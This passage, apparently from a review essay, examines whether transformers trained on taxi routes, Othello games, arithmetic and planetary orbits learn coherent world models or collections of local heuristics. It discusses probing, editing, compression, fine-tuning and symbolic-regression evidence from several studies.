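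Slips also can't fully explain the compression scores. A smaller random-walk model with longer training slips on 0.56% of moves, about a third as often as the large one, but its compression score is 0.523, compared with 0.524 for the large model. If compression depended mainly on slips, the smaller model should have scored clearly higher.

### How much a repair restores

Beckmann and colleagues tried to repair the large model by adding the true intersection's direction to its activation after every turn. In the detour test, they forced the model to take its least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, as long as the destination stayed within reach.

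| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair removes most of the illegal rides but leaves about three quarters of the detour failures and two thirds of the compression failures. Some of these may remain because the edit acts at a single layer with a fixed strength. But they could equally come from gaps in the map, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

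The improvement in legal rides is also weaker evidence for a map than it looks. The researchers supplied the correct position, and each intersection's direction already contains its list of legal turns. A model that had learned only those lists, and not how streets connect the intersections, should improve too. The claim that the model has a map therefore depends on the tests of where each street leads.

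Better training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once. They also trained one of these models to predict its next activation from its current activation and the next turn. An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces it to condense the past into a state that it can update, but the extra objective rewards doing so.

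This model's routes were valid 95% of the time with random detours at three quarters of the turns, compared with 85% for the smaller model trained only to predict the next token. The map drawn from the larger model's routes had only scattered false streets, most of them local. Teoh and colleagues report that compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.523 and 0.556 for the two models with the original benchmark code, so the gain in compression is probably small.

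### The models trained on shortest routes

The defence of the random-walk model does not extend to the two taxi models trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on all three:

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with delays | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded correctly on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the taxi's encoded position usually changes the turn as predicted | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
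| Next intersection recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The models trained on efficient routes, which failed after a few detours, have a working sense of direction but apparently no reliable map. Quanta Magazine illustrated the lack of a coherent map with the damage done by a 1% detour rate, but at that rate 99% of the random-walk model's routes were still valid.

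The 12.7% figure is compatible with the 2024 study, in which a linear probe decoded the position from the shortest-path model with 91% accuracy, because the two numbers measure different things. The 2024 figure is an average over all examples, while the new one is the share of intersections that pass a 90% threshold. If a decoder were right on 85% of visits to every intersection, its average would be 85%, but no intersection would pass.

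The decoders also differ. On the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe identified the taxi's position correctly 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the nearest-average decoder. A trained probe can learn weights that cancel out the overlap between intersections, while an average can't. But the probe was less effective for controlling the position. Moving the taxi's represented position along the probe's directions changed the turn as predicted in only 20.5% of trials, against 35.5% for the averages.

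The use of averages doesn't seem to fully explain the result for this model, because probes also had trouble with intersections left out of their training. They identified these correctly only 50.3% of the time on the shortest-path model and 33.2% on the model with delays, compared with over 99% on the random-walk models. The information is in the activations, but in a form that doesn't carry over well from one intersection to another. The retrained shortest-path model of Zhong and colleagues is consistent with this, since a probe read its position with 92.6% accuracy even though the model did badly on compression.

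Experiments on much smaller worlds also suggest that the routes used in training matter. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained models on 4 × 4 grids whose positions were randomly renamed each time, so a model had to learn the layout from the current walk. They then blanked out the activations for all earlier direction words from a given layer onwards. A model trained on random walks could no longer complete longer loops if the blanking began in the early layers, but it completed all of them if the blanking began at layer 8, because by then it had turned the directions into a position.

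Models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the direction words in every layer. One of them was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6% of straight paths across a 5 × 5 grid. The random-walk model's last layers also grouped positions by their available moves. Baumgartner and colleagues gave the models different tasks as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes.

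In some systems, wrong moves come from a wrong map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a language-model agent's internal map of the grid it was moving through. On average, 57.9% of the agent's poor moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because a grid offers few moves, but the result suggests that many of the agent's errors were reasonable choices based on a faulty map.

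### "World modeling" instead of "a world model"

Beckmann and colleagues propose studying a model's "world modeling" instead of asking whether it has a world model. By this they mean how the model represents its environment, tracks its situation and uses both to act. Their results support this approach. The shortest-path models represent direction but lack a dependable map, while the random-walk model has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. A yes-or-no answer would hide this difference and the remedies, which are probably training on more varied routes for the shortest-path models and on more long, distant rides for the random-walk model.

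The proposal also explains why people could reach opposite verdicts on the random-walk model. The model contains a world model by the standard of Li and colleagues, who look inside the network. Vafa and colleagues judge outputs, and by their standard it has not recovered the street map because it sometimes allows illegal turns.

I think we should still ask whether a model's outputs are correct, as well as whether its internal map is accurate. Someone who wants directions needs correct routes, and an accurate map is little help if the model can't use it reliably. Defenders could also blame every failure on the model losing its place and never count anything against the map. Beckmann and colleagues avoid this because their tests could have failed, and did fail on the shortest-path models. Anyone who defends another model this way should have to show that it passes similar tests, which require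 knowing the true state at each step.

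## Is there one model inside, or a collection of separate rules?

A network can keep and use an accurate board without working it out as a person would. Someone replaying an Othello game applies the same flipping rule to every move. A network could instead contain hundreds of narrow rules, called heuristics, that each cover a few squares and together usually give the right board. Some researchers think a "bag of heuristics" produces both Othello-GPT's board and language models' answers to arithmetic problems.

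### Two rules from Othello-GPT

Most of the evidence comes from single neurons in the feed-forward steps. A neuron computes one number from the residual stream $x$, and the network adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number:

$$f = \sum_n m_n(x)\, v_n$$

Here $m_n(x)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is its vector. A neuron can therefore work as an if-then rule. If $x$ contains a certain pattern, the neuron pushes the stream in a certain direction.

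Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, describes what a group of student researchers found in 2024 when they examined Othello-GPT's neurons. Two of the rules were:

- If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".
- If B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty.

The second rule is always right, because B4 starts empty and discs never leave the board. It also supplies part of what the first rule needs to know. The first rule is right only some of the time, because it ignores colour. Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so "yours" means black:

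| B4, C4, D4 before the move | After the move | The first rule is |
|---|---|---|
| ○ ○ ● | ● ● ● | right |
| ○ ● ● | ● ● ● | right |
| ○ ● ○ | ● ● ○ | wrong about D4 |
| ● ○ ○ | ● ○ ○ | wrong about C4 and D4 |

In the last row, A4 was legal only because it trapped discs in another direction. The students found that rules like this sometimes contradict one another, but the total is almost always right because so many neurons contribute to each square. They conjectured that the network has no compact algorithm for deciding who owns a disc.

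### Finding the rules automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaced inspection by hand with decision trees, which predict a number from the answers to a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is E2 mine?". The researchers trained a tree for each neuron to predict its activity from the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions. The answers that led to high activity gave the neuron's rule in readable form.

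In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may still follow rules that are too long for the trees to capture. For example, a move that traps three discs is legal only if five squares have the right contents (the empty square, the three discs and the disc at the far end), and a tree limited to four questions cannot check all five.

When the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Deleting the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

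A finer experiment tested whether a neuron's rule describes what the neuron does. For each playable square, the researchers chose two lines of three squares, either of which would make a move there legal. They deleted the neurons whose rules matched the first line and measured how much probability the move lost. For the control, they used positions where the second line made the same move legal instead.

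| Share of positions where the move's probability fell | Legal through the first line | Legal through the second line |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| below 10%, leaving out the 12 squares around the centre | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| below 1%, leaving out the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% | 0.8% |

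The damage is concentrated where the rules predict it, so these neurons do specialise in particular lines. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Either the trees missed many of the neurons involved, or the network has several ways to recognise the same legal move. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Maar, which found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not reduce to local rules. "Bag of heuristics" therefore describes part of the network well.

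### Positions and the rules that change them

Cao and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT also represents the rules by which the board changes. They took legal Othello games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and recorded the model's layer-5 activation at that move. The illegal move could be on an occupied square, on an empty square where it trapped no discs, or on a square where only the opponent could have moved.

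A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A probe that also had to identify the type of violation was 78% accurate, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, which is odd because a repeated square can be detected from the list of moves alone. A likely reason is that the network never saw an illegal move in training, so training did not reward detecting one. The signal the probe picks up would then be a by-product of other processing.

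Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

Illegal moves tended to produce shorter steps than legal moves at the same stage of the game. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranked them correctly 68% of the time, and 76% of the time when the illegal move trapped nothing. Such a move also flips nothing, so the internal board may have less to change. If so, the detector measures the size of the update rather than whether the network represents the move as illegal.

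The paper's appendix has more direct evidence about change. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 legal moves that flipped exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move from the same position that left that disc alone. A probe's reading of the disc differed between the two moves by 14 units of log-odds, or a factor of about a million in the odds. The network thus changes its representation of the right disc for the right move. A good collection of local rules would do the same, however, and Cao and colleagues leave interventions on the legality signal to later work.

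A rule for how the state changes also may not appear in the activations. A pocket calculator adds correctly because of its wiring, and no number inside it stands for the rule of addition. Othello-GPT's rules could similarly be in its weights, where probes of activations cannot find them.

### The same dispute about arithmetic

Researchers have asked whether language models use an algorithm when they answer short sums immediately. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. Neurons in the second half of the network then build up the answer, and about 200 per layer are enough for most of the model's performance.

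The neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. For 226 − 68, one active neuron boosts every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond to the remainder of a number after division, to a digit pattern, or to the range one of the inputs falls in. Rough rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts 150 to 180, a second boosts 130 to 160, and a third boosts numbers ending in 8. The only number all three boost is 158, the correct answer.

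Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. They also checked copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. Heuristics accounted for most of its arithmetic from the earliest copy that could do sums well, and nothing more general replaced them later.

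Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found more order in the same kind of model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, they identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They ran a model on 347 + 231 (which is 578) and replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity during 261 + 512 (which is 773). The answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, swaps in addition gave exactly the predicted combination of digits 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the 70-billion-parameter model.

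When the swapped units should have produced a carry, the tens digit usually did not change, so the model probably handles carrying elsewhere. Baeumel and colleagues also examined some neurons individually and found that one responding to even answers belonged to the units group, while one responding to answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that Nikankin's heuristics may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure, though this part of their study was small. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one pathway estimates the rough size of a sum and another gets its last digit.

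Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, go further and propose a single algorithm. They found that models represent a number $a$ partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on several circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all sit at the same point. To add 5, the model rotates that point halfway round, to the place shared by all numbers ending in 2. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small transformer that uses this kind of rotation on several circles at once. It was trained only on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one of the numbers with a version built from only these nine quantities. This restored most of the model's preference for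 the right answer (7.2 points on their scale, compared with 8.3 for the full activation). The fit was poorer for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to one region of the $T = 10$ circle will be active whenever the answer ends in a certain digit, so Nikankin's method would label it a remainder heuristic. A neuron that responds to the line will look like a range heuristic. It is still unclear whether the same rotation works equally well for all numbers. GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 only 80.5% of the time, so if it has a general procedure, it applies it unreliably.

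Heuristics can also be general in a different sense, if the model uses the same ones whatever format a problem comes in. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A common core of neurons accounted for much of the computation in all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format and failed in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons fixed almost none.

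The repair is less impressive than it sounds, because the copied neurons may already encode the answer by that stage. The study's results also suggest treating the neurons' heuristic labels with caution. Nearly all the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication fitted some heuristic in every format, but on average only 31% fitted exactly the same set of heuristics in all three formats.

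### Mitchell's argument

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell borrows a scale of models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, using the solar system as the example. A look-up table contains only stored answers to particular questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where the planets will be next month. A simulator can also show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell compares the geography in word vectors to a map, and a language model's ability to track who does what in a story to an orrery. She knows of little evidence that language models contain anything like a simulator.

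Mitchell was unimpressed by the original two-layer probes of Othello-GPT but changed her mind when linear probes worked, a result she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove. She accepts that the network's internal board affects its moves. But she also expects a world model to be abstract and easy to use, and thinks that local rules would make this board more like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Such rules predict well but could not easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board. She suggests that people form abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, while a large network has room for an enormous number of specific rules. In her view, relying on such rules may be why language models still fail in unfamiliar situations. Models have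 improved greatly since she wrote this in February 2025, but better performance does not show whether they use abstract models or many specific rules.

### Replies

One reply is that every computation looks like a collection of local rules when examined closely. A chip that adds numbers is made of simple switches, none of which can add on its own. A transformer is especially likely to look this way because of its design. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time over a game of up to 60 moves. It also can't start from its finished board for the previous move, because early layers can read only the early layers of previous tokens, where that board is unfinished too. Combining many partial clues at once, and correcting them in later layers, may be close to the best it can do.

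This reply shows that local rules are compatible with an algorithm, but not that Othello-GPT has one. A chip's switches follow a design that works for every number, whereas the network's neurons might follow no common plan.

A stronger reply is that the rules produce a real board. The network trained on random games does almost perfectly on the probing, editing and compression tests. So for the board itself, Quanta Magazine is wrong to conclude that researchers looking for world models find pieces instead of a whole, like the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. The rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 appear to apply rules to a board that earlier layers have assembled, since decision trees predicted their activity about equally well from the true board and from the network's own internal board.

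The remaining disagreement is about how compact the internal model is, which is a matter of degree. The rule for a legal Othello move fits in a sentence, but it covers many separate patterns, one for each combination of a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. A line of $L$ squares contains $(L-1)(L-2)$ of these patterns. All the rows, columns and diagonals together contain 1,036, or 960 without those for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in every layer, enough for a separate neuron for each pattern.

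This weakens the comparison with epicycles. Ptolemy's system was wrong about how the planets move, whereas a complete list of 960 patterns would be right about every legal move in Othello and would only fail to extend to larger boards. On a 10 × 10 board, the same sentence covers 2,148 patterns, most of them new. Arithmetic is different because no list of patterns can cover every number. Nikankin and colleagues make the same point, and so find it more surprising that language models use heuristics for arithmetic.

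### Evidence that could decide it

Some of the best-known Othello results don't help distinguish a single model from a collection of separate rules. Leaving a quarter of the possible games out of training ruled out memorisation of whole games, but the remaining games contained the same short lines of discs, so the network could have learned local rules from them. Editing the network's internal board into positions that no game can reach ruled out memorisation of positions, but a network that applies local rules to its internal board would pass that test too.

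A better test would be to train a network on data where one pattern is rare but its mirror images on other parts of the board are common. The network should handle the rare pattern nearly as well as the others if it learns one general procedure from all of them together, and do badly on it if it has to learn a separate rule for each pattern from that pattern's own examples. A similar test for arithmetic would leave most sums in one range of numbers out of the training data.

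Mitchell's larger board could also help, but Othello-GPT can't play on one yet because its vocabulary has only 60 squares. Researchers would have to add the new squares, then compare how much more training Othello-GPT needs with how much a network trained from scratch needs. If Othello-GPT needed much less, that would suggest it had learned something general about trapping discs.

Deleting parts of the network also provides evidence, because the damage should affect all cases if one procedure handles them, but only some cases if the network uses separate rules. The Othello and arithmetic experiments both found the second pattern, though only partly, because other neurons compensated. The strictest test of the bag of heuristics would be to write out all the rules, build a network from them by hand, and see whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. So far, the trees that stand in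 for Othello-GPT's neurons reproduce much of its accuracy, but they meet the researchers' standard for fewer than half the neurons in layer 5.

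## Does a model apply what it has learned to new tasks?

If a network has learned how a domain works, that knowledge should help with tasks it wasn't trained on, while rules that fit only the training task may not. In the standard example, from astronomy, Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than predicting orbits. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits almost perfectly, then tested whether it had learned anything beyond that, such as Newton's law.

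### Scoring a model by how it generalises

A few examples are always compatible with many rules, and every learner tends to adopt some rules rather than others. This tendency is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model that has learned a domain's states should generalise in terms of those states. For a domain with finitely many states, they test this as follows:

1. Label every state 0 or 1 at random.
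2. Fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
3. Collect the model's labels for sequences it was not fine-tuned on.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy of the model, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the results. Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label that the model gives to sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the state that $x$ leads to. Then

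$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB (for "respecting state") is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same label. D-IB (for "distinguishing state") is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different labels. Neither score measures whether the labels are correct.

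The simplest domain in the paper is a line with five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each token moves one step left (L), one step right (R) or not at all. Suppose that after one round of fine-tuning a model gives these labels:

| Sequence | Leads to position | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 |
| R R L | 2 | 1 |
| R R | 3 | 1 |
| R R R L | 3 | 0 |

Two pairs of sequences share a position. The pair at position 2 agrees and the pair at position 3 does not, so R-IB is 1/2. The other four pairs are at different positions, and two of them agree (R R matches both sequences at position 2), so D-IB is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2.

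Even a perfect model averages a D-IB of only 0.5 over many rounds, because random labelling gives two positions the same label half the time. The table shows what four imaginary models would score if all five positions were equally common.

| What determines the model's label | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing (always the same label) | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss for each sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
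| Which moves are legal | 1 | 0.35 |

The last row requires a calculation. L is illegal at position 1 and R at position 5, while positions 2, 3 and 4 allow every move, so a model that attends only to legal moves can't tell those three apart. There are ten pairs of different positions. Three pairs always agree and the other seven agree half the time, so the agreement rate is (3 + 3.5)/10 = 0.65.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would turn 0.35 into 0.7. (An appendix describes the scale in reverse, but the rest of the paper treats higher as better.) On the five-position line, a transformer trained to predict the next move always chose a legal one, but its R-IB was only 0.48 and its D-IB was 0.68. The same network without that training scored 0.27 on R-IB and 0.74 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from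 token to token, did much better than the trained transformer, at 0.78 and 0.92.

### Good orbits, no law of gravity

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get on this task, since the paper's error figures imply that repeating a planet's last position would score more than 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from that method.

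Under Newton's laws, how bodies move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

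$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. On our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training data, the predictions were poor. For a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of the model's predictions, and got a different formula each time:

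| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas the search found don't contain the distance. The search itself can work, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

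Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that its predictions break Newton's law. All five samples came from the same test, and when no short formula fits, small differences between samples can change which complicated formula the search finds.

A light planet's orbit depends very little on its mass, so the task could be considered unfair. The researchers therefore included two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

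The paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although the task has a short solution. In the paper's sample prompt, multiplying either of the first two known forces by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, and the remaining forces can be calculated from that constant. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

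More recent work suggests that a system can also find the right law and still predict poorly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes AI systems that had to discover the laws of invented universes. In one universe, gravity weakened with distance to the power of about 2.3 instead of 2. The systems recovered this exponent in four of five runs, but only one run passed the long-range prediction test. The experiment was far from complete, so these results are mostly anecdotal.

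### Othello boards that allow the same moves

The Othello results are surprising because earlier work found that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to choose moves and, when trained on random games, passes the compression and distinction tests almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues trained a similar transformer and four other networks on 20 million games, then ran the fine-tuning test with random labels for boards. "From scratch" means the network had not trained on Othello games before it was given the labels.

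| Network | R-IB, from scratch | R-IB, after Othello | D-IB, from scratch | D-IB, after Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Learning Othello raised R-IB in the four networks that carry a running state but did not change the transformer's. D-IB fell for all five, so after learning the game they were more likely to give different boards the same label.

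The likely reason is that training on moves rewards a network for predicting legal moves. Suppose White is to move and a row reads "empty, black, black, white" on one board and "empty, black, white, white" on another. White can play on the empty square in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter for the next move. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. When networks were fine-tuned to output the whole board, their boards often had errors but still implied the right legal moves. The taxi model seems to show the same effect when it places intersections with the same legal turns close together.

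Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the training signal. The error on the next move directly trains the network to represent the squares that affect that move. It can also learn to represent the other squares indirectly, because they may matter for later moves and because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game. In their Othello transformer, linear probes read the squares irrelevant to the next move less accurately than the relevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But the probes still read the irrelevant squares better than chance, so the network represents more of the board than the legal moves alone, though some squares less accurately than others.

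Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks". Their own appendix gives a reason to doubt this. They also fine-tuned the networks on three natural questions about the board, and the transformer did much better if it had learned Othello first:

| Question | From scratch | After Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
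| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Counting discs involves every square, including those that don't affect the next move, so the transformer must have carried over some information about the whole board. Predicting random labels is a more unusual task, because one board's label doesn't help predict the label of a similar board.

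The paper argues that the two scores matter in practice because they correlate strongly with accuracy on the three questions. It combines them as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher combined score tended to do worse on the new tasks. Much of this comes from the untrained RNN, which had an almost perfect D-IB but poor accuracy.

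The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 labelled examples, the transformer's R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500, they were 0.578 and 0.853. After little fine-tuning, a network gives nearly the same answer to every input, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB regardless of what it has learned about Othello. The finding that networks confuse boards with the same legal moves is more secure than the low scores, because it comes from comparing two kinds of pair under the same conditions.

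### Did the tokens spoil the map?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the orbit model failed and blame its design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each token, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained model's token vectors and recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the token vectors, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. They argue that a model must compute distances reliably to compute gravity.

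On a simpler task, predicting waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, \frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

By this formula, a map with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to be equally good. Using fewer bins would reduce the data needed but make positions coarser. If 128 bins covered the 100 astronomical units of the original experiment, each would be 0.78 units wide, while the Earth is only one unit from the sun.

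Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. One reason is that small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in, and the simulated planet can fall into the sun or fly off. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With this change, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

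The resulting network still did not favour forces. When it could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it could see only two, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough to take a step with Newton's law:

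$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards a sun of mass $M$. A network limited to two positions has to compute something like that last term. The network with the longer context made better long-range predictions, so ordinary training for accuracy favours Kepler's solution over Newton's.

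This result shows that transformers can represent forces, but it does more to explain the original failure than to refute it. Liu and colleagues simulated a single sun of fixed mass with one time interval, which makes the force a fixed function of the planet's position. They also relied on linear probes and did not run the fine-tuning test, so nobody knows whether their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

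Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to testing that. They kept the 7,000 bins and fine-tuned models on 25 force labels per orbit. The average cosine similarity between predicted and true force directions was 0.337 for a plain model and 0.544 for a model that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how each body's representation changes over time. This supports the view that the original design was part of the problem. However, 0.544 is still low, given that the force always points at the star, and the result comes from one training run per model.

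### Absent, or not drawn on?

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes one of the researchers behind the fine-tuning test as saying that a system would need to "have a world model to adapt to any possible task". A model that fails to adapt may lack a world model, but it may also have one that fine-tuning doesn't draw on or damages.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, found evidence of damage. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of getting the force out of it, on solar systems unlike those in training:

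| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning mostly altered the middle and later layers, which then encoded a planet's speed and distance less clearly. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues think this led the model to discard information it had needed for the full range of systems. The result also counts against the claim that a model with a poor map in its token vectors cannot have learned gravity, because later layers evidently corrected much of the map.

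However, a correlation of 0.91 does not show that the model has learned Newton's law. The probe's predictions were off by 24.5% on average, and if the model encodes distance and speed to make forecasts, a probe could approximate the force from those without the model ever computing it. No one has edited this force signal to see whether the model's predicted orbits change to match.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulation of exploding stars. The networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes could recover almost no information about the gas's energy. Fine-tuning the whole network still gave a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task from the new labels.

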